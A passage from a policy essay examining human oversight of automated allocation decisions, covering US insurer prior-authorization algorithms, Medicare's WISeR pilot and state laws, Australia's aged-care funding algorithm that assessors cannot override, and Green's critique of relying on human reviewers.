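Checking a random sample of the remaining files would catch a few of those errors. Giving the caseworker a different job from the machine's may be more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments before mid-2023 in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task, too few to show a clear benefit. In their 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though they caution that other features of those experiments could explain this. At the city agency, the caseworker could phone applicants before the model calculates a score and ask about falls, washing and who else is at home, instead of second-guessing the score afterwards.

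## Health insurance: the machine sorts, a clinician signs

American health insurers already divide the work between software and people, but in a different way. Many treatments need prior authorization, meaning the insurer will pay only if the doctor gets its approval in advance. The insurer checks whether the patient's plan covers the treatment and whether the patient needs it (medical necessity). Some states and the federal Medicare agency let software approve a request by itself but allow only a clinician to deny one.

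Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. The doctor's office uploads the diagnosis, scans and notes. Software compares them with the insurer's criteria, such as how long the pain has lasted and which treatments the patient has tried. If everything matches, the office gets an approval within minutes. If something is missing or doesn't fit, the software passes the request to a nurse or doctor working for the insurer. Either can approve it or ask for more information, and a clinician with the right licence can deny it. The patient can appeal against a denial.

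Unlike the city agency, the insurer has no fixed number of places. When it denies an injection, the money stays in the pool that pays for everyone's treatment and, at a private insurer, for profits. No other patient gets that injection instead, so a clinician who approves a doubtful request does not take a place from the next person on a list.

### Why only a denial needs a signature

The case for treating approvals and denials differently depends on who suffers from a mistake. If software wrongly approves an injection, the insurer wastes money and the patient gets a treatment that does little good. If the insurer wrongly denies it, the patient stays in pain or pays the bill. When wrongful denials are much worse, it makes sense to focus clinicians' time on requests that might be wrongly denied.

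Most patients can also get a quick answer. Humata Health, which reviews Medicare requests in Oklahoma, approves 88% of them immediately, its chief executive told Think Global Health. A physician and a nurse review the other 12%.

The arrangement also limits the harm a careless reviewer can do. The city agency's caseworker could turn a correct result into a wrongful refusal. A clinician who sees only the requests that the software would have refused can't add a wrongful denial, although she may fail to prevent one. If she overrides the software by mistake, she grants an unnecessary approval.

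But the software determines who faces a possible denial. Suppose an insurer receives 400 requests from large hospitals and 400 from small rural clinics, and all 800 meet its criteria. The rural clinics write shorter notes, so the software sends a clinician 80 of their requests and only 20 from the hospitals. She wrongly denies one in ten requests from either group, so eight rural patients and two hospital patients lose their treatment. An audit of her decisions would find no bias, because the difference comes from which requests the software sent her. The other 90 patients whose requests she reviewed get their treatment, but they have to wait for it.

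The line between an approval and a denial is not always clear. If a doctor asks for 30 days of nursing care and software approves 17, the insurer might count that as an approval, although the patient has lost 13 days.

### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT on nH Predict, a tool made by the company naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with earlier patients. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, it estimated 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying for her nursing home, although her medical notes showed that she still couldn't dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge decided that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care.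 By then, she had spent her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

Even an accurate average would be too short for many patients. If people like Walter need 16.6 days on average, some need 12 and others 25, and the estimate alone can't show how many she needs.

UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. STAT reported that managers told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions, and later within 1%. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, a stay that ran a week longer than predicted would pressure staff to shorten others.

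UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care, and that physicians, not the tool, make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. This could be true even if the targets had a large effect, because a physician can sign every denial while the employees who prepare the files are under pressure to end each stay on the predicted day.

The families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals, and the insurer usually loses both, so appeals correct very few denials. The figures don't show that 900 of the denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

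In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families could therefore argue that the company broke a promise by letting an algorithm make them, but the judge did not decide whether it had done so.

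Cigna, another large insurer, had an earlier system in which doctors signed denials in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and took place after treatment, so it did not keep anyone from getting care.

### Medicare's pilot in six states

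Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, is now testing a similar arrangement. The private insurers that run Medicare Advantage have long used prior authorization, but traditional Medicare rarely did. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has now introduced it for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The model is due to run for six years and, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, applies to services provided from 15 January 2026.

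The 13 services include steroid injections in the spine, fusion of bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, incontinence devices and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. CMS excludes emergency care, inpatient-only services and any service whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

CMS argues that Medicare is paying for treatments that patients don't need. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* quotes the head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, as saying the aim was to give people the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you". The health department's inspector general had found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, and warned of fraud. CMS also says the pilot leaves the coverage criteria unchanged and requires the same documents as before, only earlier. For a doctor,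 submitting them earlier can be better than having Medicare refuse to pay after the treatment.

The argument is strongest for skin substitutes, but most of the patients affected seek other treatments. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis of Medicare claims data by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that skin substitutes made up 83% of national spending on the selected services in 2024. Only 9% of the patients received them, while 86% received treatment for orthopaedic pain. In the six states, about 207,500 people received at least one of the selected services that year. Rising prices caused most of the growth in spending on skin substitutes, and prior authorization does not change prices. On the day the pilot began, CMS introduced a fixed national rate for skin substitutes, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%.

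### Who decides, and who profits

Each state has one private contractor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure in a legal determination, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026). A doctor can ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The companies that process Medicare's payments must follow the contractor's decision. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, the ordinary appeals process applies.

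CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every denial. KFF describes this review as a second opinion that the contractor must get before it denies a request on the basis of AI. If so, the clinician starts with a file that software has already marked as doubtful, which makes automation bias more likely.

Accounts differ on who makes the decisions in the pilot, so it is unclear who should explain to a patient why she can't have an injection. A software engineer at one of the contractors told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI does little that older text-analysis software couldn't do. CMS says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. GAO concluded that the pilot had in effect given the contractors the authority to decide.

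CMS pays the contractors a share of the money Medicare saves when they deny a request and no paid claim follows. They earn nothing from a denial that an appeal reverses. The share is as much as 20% according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), and up to 25% according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which cites internal documents. According to the newsletter, CMS's actuary also warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". A nerve stimulator would have cost Medicare $17,200 on average in KFF's data, and a 20% share of that is $3,440.

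CMS pays contractors less if they score badly on quality, which includes accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. From these records, EFF found that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%.

A cut of that size could discourage a contractor from making a few wrongful denials, but not from making many. Suppose a contractor makes 900 justified denials, each worth one unit of pay, then adds unjustified ones that nobody appeals, and these trigger a 10% cut in all its pay. With 100 extra denials, it gets 90% of 1,000, or 900 units, the same as it would have earned honestly. With 300 extra denials, it gets 90% of 1,200, or 1,080 units. CMS can also withhold payment entirely or end the contract, so deterrence depends largely on whether CMS detects the wrongful denials.

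### Delays, denials and requests nobody makes

CMS expects contractors to answer routine requests within 72 hours. U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* includes some of the first figures on actual waiting times, which came from hospitals in Washington state. The University of Washington's medical system reported in April that answers took 15 to 20 days on average and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks.

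Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when Medicare denies treatment, so these are not neutral sources. The medical system says approval took one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones before the pilot, but these figures are also hard to interpret because traditional Medicare seldom required approval. But CMS's own records support the complaint about delay. EFF found many late answers in them, and a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

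One of the patients in Cantwell's report is Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, denied him an injection on 4 March. His doctor's office appealed, and he got approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. His wife said there "has to be a human touch in any authorization", though the rules already required a clinician to review the denial.

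In Texas, contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Out of every 1,000 requests, 380 were not approved at first, and 220 of those were approved later. This could mean that physicians are good at correcting the software, that the software holds up many requests needlessly, or both. The figures don't show how many of the remaining 160 patients should have had their treatment.

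Critics compare the 84% with an approval rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage. That comparison is weak, because Medicare chose the WISeR services for their risk of waste, whereas Medicare Advantage plans review many other kinds of care. The variation between contractors is more worrying. According to EFF, two of them denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. A patient's chances of approval therefore depended partly on which company had the contract and whether its software was ready.

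Innovaccer's stopgap at least failed in the patient's favour. But if a contractor's software breaks down and every request waits for a clinician, patients can lose weeks without anyone signing a denial.

The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, reported in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared changes in traditional Medicare in the six pilot states with changes in the rest of the country, using the two years before the launch and the first six months after it. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other selected services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

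Denials may not account for the whole drop. Some patients were probably still waiting when the study ended, and some doctors may have stopped recommending treatments that now involve more paperwork. The rule that a clinician must review every denial does not protect patients whose doctors never submit a request.

### Congress and the plan to expand

Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department argued that its notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed in May 2026 and classified the notice as a rule that Congress could review and reject. It considered the requirement for a clinician but found that new decision-makers, new technology and pay linked to savings could still affect which claims succeed. GAO did not rule on whether the denials were justified or on the quality of the software.

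The determination allowed opponents to force a vote in the Senate. In July, Republicans defeated the attempt to end the pilot in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The count was 50 to 46, according to Common Dreams' *'Their Goal Is to Destroy Medicare'*. In June, the House Appropriations Committee had voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but both chambers would have had to approve its amendment.

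Within three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six contractors for information or a plan to correct their failings, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. It also planned to exempt reliable doctors from review, starting in Washington in July. To qualify, a doctor needs at least ten requests and an approval rate of 90%, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The exemption would reduce delays, but in a state where the contractor denies too many requests, even a careful doctor may not reach 90%.

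In November 2026, the pilot was still running and CMS still intended to expand it. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services the pilot might add. A 15-day wait for these services would do much more harm than it does for most of those now in the pilot.

### What state laws can enforce

Several states have written the clinician's role into law for private insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Among other conditions, the software must not base its output solely on group data.

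Arizona's HB 2175 focuses more on the clinician's reasoning. The law, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm alert, requires clinical staff to "individually review" each denial of prior authorization. Medical directors must reach their own medical conclusion and "may not rely solely" on recommendations from any other source. Maryland and Nebraska require less. Their laws prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on an automated result. Indiana requires a person to check the patient's medical record before an insurer uses an automated process to reduce a claim on grounds of medical necessity.

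A regulator can enforce some of this by checking ordinary records to see whether a clinician signed the denial, had the right licence and opened the file. Batch signatures like those ProPublica described at Cigna would plainly violate a duty to review each case individually. California also requires insurers to make their software available for inspection.

Independent judgment is much harder to prove. A medical director who spends two minutes on a file and agrees with the software can say that she considered the patient's history and reached her own view. Neither SB 1120 nor HB 2175 sets a minimum time per file or requires a test of how many wrong recommendations she catches. The word "solely" also helps the insurer, since one sentence about the patient's scan may be enough to show that she relied on something else. California's condition about group data has the same weakness, because a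 tool like nH Predict applies group data to an individual's age, diagnosis and living situation, and its maker can argue that the output is not based on group data alone.

The bans on delay could in principle apply to the sorting itself. When software approves one request at once and sends another to a clinician, the second patient waits because of an automated result. But a law that requires clinicians to review possible denials must allow time for the review, so a court would probably object only to an excessive wait.

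The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva (2026) identifies federal preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law in some areas, as a limit on what states can do about coverage algorithms. Better drafting of state laws wouldn't remove this limit. States can regulate insurers that sell policies to their residents, but under ERISA, a 1974 federal law, they generally can't apply their insurance rules to employers that pay workers' medical bills themselves. Most Americans with insurance through work are covered this way. Federal law also overrides nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected Frances Walter even if she had lived in California.

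Arizona has both HB 2175 and the WISeR pilot, so three neighbours in Phoenix who need the same spinal injection may have different protections. The first is insured by a state-regulated company, where a medical director must exercise independent judgment before denying her request. The second works for a company that funds its own health plan, which the state law generally can't regulate. The third is on traditional Medicare, so her request goes to Zyter, Arizona's WISeR contractor. CMS requires a clinician there to review any denial, but Zyter earns more if the denial stands.

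## When the reviewer may not override: Australian aged care

When an older person in Australia applies for home care, an assessor interviews them, but software sets the funding. Since 1 November 2025, the assessor has had no power to change that result, even when she is sure it is wrong. This is nearly the opposite of Arizona's approach, which requires a medical director to reach her own conclusion before she denies a treatment.

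The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and gardening so that people can stay out of nursing homes. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

### An interview, then a calculation

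The assessor completes a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). It includes 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for mobility, memory and depression, and she uses the ones that fit the person she is assessing. After she enters the answers, one algorithm sets the funding level and another sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described the funding algorithm in emails and staff guidance that it released under freedom-of-information law. The calculation has three layers. The first covers what the person can do, such as walking or washing. The second considers how well the person's needs are already met, for instance by a daughter who cooks. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make the person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and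 support. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas whose weights come from statistical patterns in earlier data).

The algorithm can classify someone as ineligible, refer them to a separate programme of more basic help, or assign them to one of eight Support at Home levels. When Support at Home began, annual funding ranged from about A$11,000 at the lowest level to about A$78,000 at the highest. Level 4 provided about A$7,700 a year more than level 3, enough for roughly an hour and a half of help a week at A$100 an hour.

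The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions*, a notice under the Aged Care Act, lists the funding level for ongoing home support as an automated decision. The assessor still has to accept the result on her screen, so she meets the strict definition of a human in the loop, although accepting is all she can do. A second official, the assessment delegate, formally approves the services but can't change the level either. Both officials plainly lack causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight.

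### The day before the new law

HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they could apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant in the working group that helped design the IAT, said the group had intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. She called the finished system a betrayal of that intention.

On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department issued a revised manual. An assessor may still override the tool to recommend a nursing home or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. In its prepared answers, the department ruled out an exception for First Nations people and said assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests for them instead.

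On the department's reading, assessors must comply because the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and don't permit any level other than the one the tool produces. The department justified the government's decision to write the Rules this way on grounds of consistency.

### The case for a ban

The department told assessment organisations that the algorithm gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs. The department has also said that money for aged care is limited and that standardisation helps share it fairly.

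This is a serious argument. Suppose two neighbours have the same arthritis and lack of family help, but one has an assessor who often raises the level and the other has one who never does. The difference between them is then A$7,700 a year, though their needs are the same. Families who know how to press a case would probably gain most from a sympathetic assessor, much as Huq feared that wealthy parents would gain most from grade appeals.

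Small increases by assessors also add up. If assessors raised a tenth of the 390,000 packages by one level, at A$7,700 each, the cost would be about A$300 million a year, enough to pay for some 10,000 people at level 4. An assessor who raises the level for the woman who can't get out of the bath doesn't see the other people that money could support. Letting people change a machine's results also doesn't reliably improve them, as the American bail judges showed.

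But the ban ensures only that identical answers lead to the same level. Two assessors may still record different answers about the same person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. The department had also not enforced the quality checks in its contracts, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

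The ban may also lead assessors to use their discretion where it isn't recorded. An assessor who thinks the level is too low can go back and change "needs some help" to "needs a lot of help". This has the same effect as an override, but an override requires her to give a reason, while the questionnaire doesn't record that she changed her answer to get a higher level. There are no figures on how often this happens.

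The argument from cost is weaker than usual for the programme's first year. Head Topics reports that the MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, when providers had room for 30,000 more people. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae blamed providers' limited capacity for this. Whichever of them is right about capacity, a shortage of money did not keep those people waiting. But assigning someone a higher level also commits the government to spending in later years, so one year's surplus doesn't refute the argument.

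### What the department had tested

Accuracy matters more when assessors can't override the algorithm, because they can't correct its mistakes. The department assured its staff that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments". The assessments came from a three-month trial of the questionnaire that began in April 2023.

The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, mainly considering whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. Its brief did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The firm also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it affect anyone's funding.

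Some groups barely appeared in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, took the test for depression, and the same was true of each of the two tests for incontinence. Taylor Fry thought most participants hadn't met the criteria for taking these tests, which is probably right, but the department still had much less evidence about the people who did. The problem is worse for rare illnesses such as motor neurone disease, which causes progressive paralysis.

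According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used a person's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. If so, the target variable is expert opinion, and nobody has studied how well these assessments predict the services people later use or what happens to them. Open Forum also argues that the errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. They might, but combining imperfect measures can also average errors out, and only a test of the whole algorithm could show which happens here.

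*Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a release from the Nationals, an opposition party, says officials confirmed to senators that the department had run no live trial of the current algorithm before using it. The department told the Ombudsman that it had also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Using old assessments to adjust a formula is different from checking whether the new formula gives people the right level.

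### Three honest answers and no explanation

Suppose a woman gets level 3, but her assessor thinks she needs level 5. When the woman asks why she got level 3, the assessor truthfully replies that the tool set the level and assessors can't change it.

The woman then asks the department. Its prepared answer to doubts about the algorithm was that assessors "play a critical role" by using their clinical judgment to fill in the questionnaire. This is also true, since wrong answers lead to the wrong level, but it sends her back to the assessor she has just asked.

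The minister answers for the system as a whole. In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The phrase refers to Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the Australian government used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people didn't owe. By July, Rae was promising a new oversight mechanism, to be worked out over the winter. In October, he and the health minister conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and pointed to an independent review, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

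None of these answers is dishonest, but the woman still doesn't know why she is at level 3. The assessor who knows her circumstances doesn't know the weights, and the department's analysts, who do, have never met her.

Machine learning isn't the cause. The department says the tool is not AI, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) calls it a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*. The tool's regression equations come from data, but they stay fixed until somebody changes them, whereas Matthias's lift rewrote its own rules as it ran. The department's staff could work through the calculation behind any result by hand.

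In an internal email in October 2025, one official wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". A year later, the Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box". Both descriptions are fair, because the equations were simple enough to follow but outsiders couldn't see them. The department didn't publish information about the funding algorithm until 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was still unclear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

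Two of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, those in explanation and public accountability, therefore arose here without machine learning. They came from decisions to keep the weights out of the Rules and to take authority away from the only official who meets the applicant.

### Who asks for a review, and what it can change

A person who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Review requests rose nearly six-fold in a single year, according to the Nationals' release. That increase alone doesn't show how much worse the algorithm is than what came before, if at all, because without an override, a disagreement that the assessor might have resolved during the visit requires a formal request.

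Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision upheld | 92 | 17% |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers ruled on the merits in 224 cases and changed the decision in 132 of them, or 59%. As with the appeals against American insurers, we can't infer from this rate how many of all decisions are wrong. The 215 withdrawals are even harder to interpret. Some applicants may have got a better level through a new assessment, and others may have been too ill or tired to go on.

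The department's reading of the Rules presumably binds its reviewers too. They can correct an answer the assessor recorded wrongly and rerun the calculation. But if every answer is right and the formula undervalues the person's condition, they would be unable to assign a different level. If reviewers are bound in this way, most of the 132 successful requests exposed mistakes in the data, and people who objected to the formula had little reason to apply.

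### Pressure from the Senate

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened his investigation in April 2026. Critics immediately objected that he was examining complaints about the tool and not the tool itself. MND Australia, the motor neurone disease charity, made this point in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) on behalf of people whose condition can get much worse during a long wait.

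The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock jointly sponsored a bill to restore the override, which the Senate passed on 2 July. The governing Labor party, which controls the lower house, opposed the bill, and it has not become law.

According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result only if she believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. This protects applicants from the mistake that hurts them most. But every mistaken override would raise spending or move someone ahead of a person with a stronger claim, and no mistaken overrides in the other direction would offset this.

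*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) describes the minister's promise of his own mechanism as a concession that the Senate forced on him. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review.

### The Ombudsman's report

Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his main finding, that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One was for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and the other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

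Orange City Life reports that he concluded the department had not understood important parts of the legal rules it had drawn up itself, and might still not understand them. He also thought a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. This directly challenges the department's defence, because consistency was its reason for the ban.

He made ten recommendations, including a change in the law to let delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

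A large limit of the report is that Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or establish how often they were wrong. He had complaints, including one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* recounts. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says it has more than 150 examples of wrong results. 150 is less than one in a thousand of the 200,000 assessments in a year, but nobody knows how many wrong results went unreported. These cases show that the tool makes serious mistakes, but its error rate is unknown, so the critics who wanted someone to examine the algorithm itself were partly right.

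A month later, a Senate committee issued an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations. One was to change the law immediately to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Labor's senators reserved their view, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

Meanwhile, the government expects to open its own review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong would refer the case to the department. The advantage over giving every assessor an override is that one central team can apply the same standard everywhere and notice when the same kind of case keeps arising.

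The word "exceptional" weakens the procedure. If the formula underrates nearly everyone with a particular disease, those results are typical for the disease, so an official who asks only whether a case is unusual might reject them all. Anderson doubted that the procedure would be sufficient. The independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

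### Cancelled payments and disability budgets

Anderson had already investigated a case in which the lack of discretion was itself unlawful. That report, listed in APO's *Commonwealth Ombudsman's Office* with the subtitle "when the law is changed but the system isn't", covers Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework checks whether jobseekers meet conditions such as attending appointments, and can stop their payments if they don't. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) reports that the system automatically cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The law had changed to require discretion before a cancellation, but the agencies hadn't changed the software.

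A jobseeker in that position could argue that the law entitled her to a decision nobody had made. An applicant for home care can't argue this, because the Rules don't allow a different level. A similar absence of human judgment was illegal in the jobseeker programme, but the department reads the Rules as requiring it in home care.

Australia's disability insurance scheme is moving in a similar direction. Its planners intend to use software to generate a participant's budget after an assessment of her support needs, which many people fear will amount to "robo-planning", according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Press reports have said that staff won't be able to change the budget, while officials have said that a person will still make the decision. Both could be true, as they are in aged care, where a person accepts every result but can't alter any. A participant would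 therefore learn more by asking whether the official may approve a different budget than by asking whether a person makes the decision.

### Whether the ban is worth it

A ban on overrides could be reasonable if independent experts had tested the formula, the answers entered into it were reliable, and there was a quick way to fix it when it failed a whole group. The Australian government had met none of these conditions when it imposed the ban, and it did not yet know how much assessors would have needed to correct.

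This doesn't show that assessors would do better. Nobody has measured their accuracy either, and some overrides would bring back the differences between neighbours that the ban was meant to remove. The department could find out fairly cheaply by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding.

Suppose assessors disagree with the tool in 10,000 of 100,000 cases, and a panel of clinicians reviews a random sample of 400 of these. If the panel agrees with the assessor in 300, then about 7,500 people are at the wrong level, and an override would help most of them. If it agrees with the assessor in only 120, an unrestricted override would do more harm than good, and the department could defend its ban with evidence. Even then, the 120 cases might have something in common, such as a disease that gets worse quickly, and the department could add that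 factor to the formula or allow overrides only where it is present.

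## Governing the allocation rule itself

Most of what went wrong in Australian aged care happened before an assessor visited anyone. Officials had chosen the weights, left them out of the published Rules and removed the override, and no check on an individual case could undo those choices. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments often rely on the person at the end of the process as a safeguard, although the most important decisions come at the start.

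Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 state that staff must keep their discretion, and the other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should understand how the algorithm works, weigh everything relevant to the case and be free to disagree with the algorithm.

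### Two flaws in relying on reviewers

Green first objects that the evidence supports none of these approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in courts or child welfare, where a person already makes the final decision, and elsewhere an agency can avoid the ban by adding a person to the process. Discretion can make matters worse. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

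The requirements for meaningful review don't solve this. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training. A score can also change people's priorities. In experiments with simulated court cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score.

Some reviewers do better than this. Green acknowledges that screeners at the child-welfare hotline recognised many wrong scores. But if review works in some places and fails in others, lawmakers cannot assume that it works.

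His second objection is that this assumption does harm by reassuring officials that they can safely adopt a doubtful algorithm and by shifting blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the person who operates it. Austria's employment service praised its profiling algorithm as objective and precise, then defended it against critics as a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

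Green is also more critical of the Loomis ruling than Rubel and colleagues are. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that changes no decisions. If courts want the score to affect decisions, they should ask whether it is good enough.

Better reviewers would not fully answer the second objection. Even if the city agency's caseworker corrected every wrong score, the target variable would stay the same, and the agency could answer complaints about that variable by pointing to her excellent record.

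### Justification before use

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. In the first of two stages, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, he considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open, rigorous tests.

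An algorithm can make most of the decisions if it is trustworthy and discretion matters little. People should decide alone when discretion matters a great deal and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

An agency that relies on reviewers must also produce evidence that they can do the job. Green suggests testing people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public, which is quick, and then with practitioners. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after launch.

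In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants surveillance technology must report on the technology's uses and effects to the City Council, which discusses the report at an open meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal.

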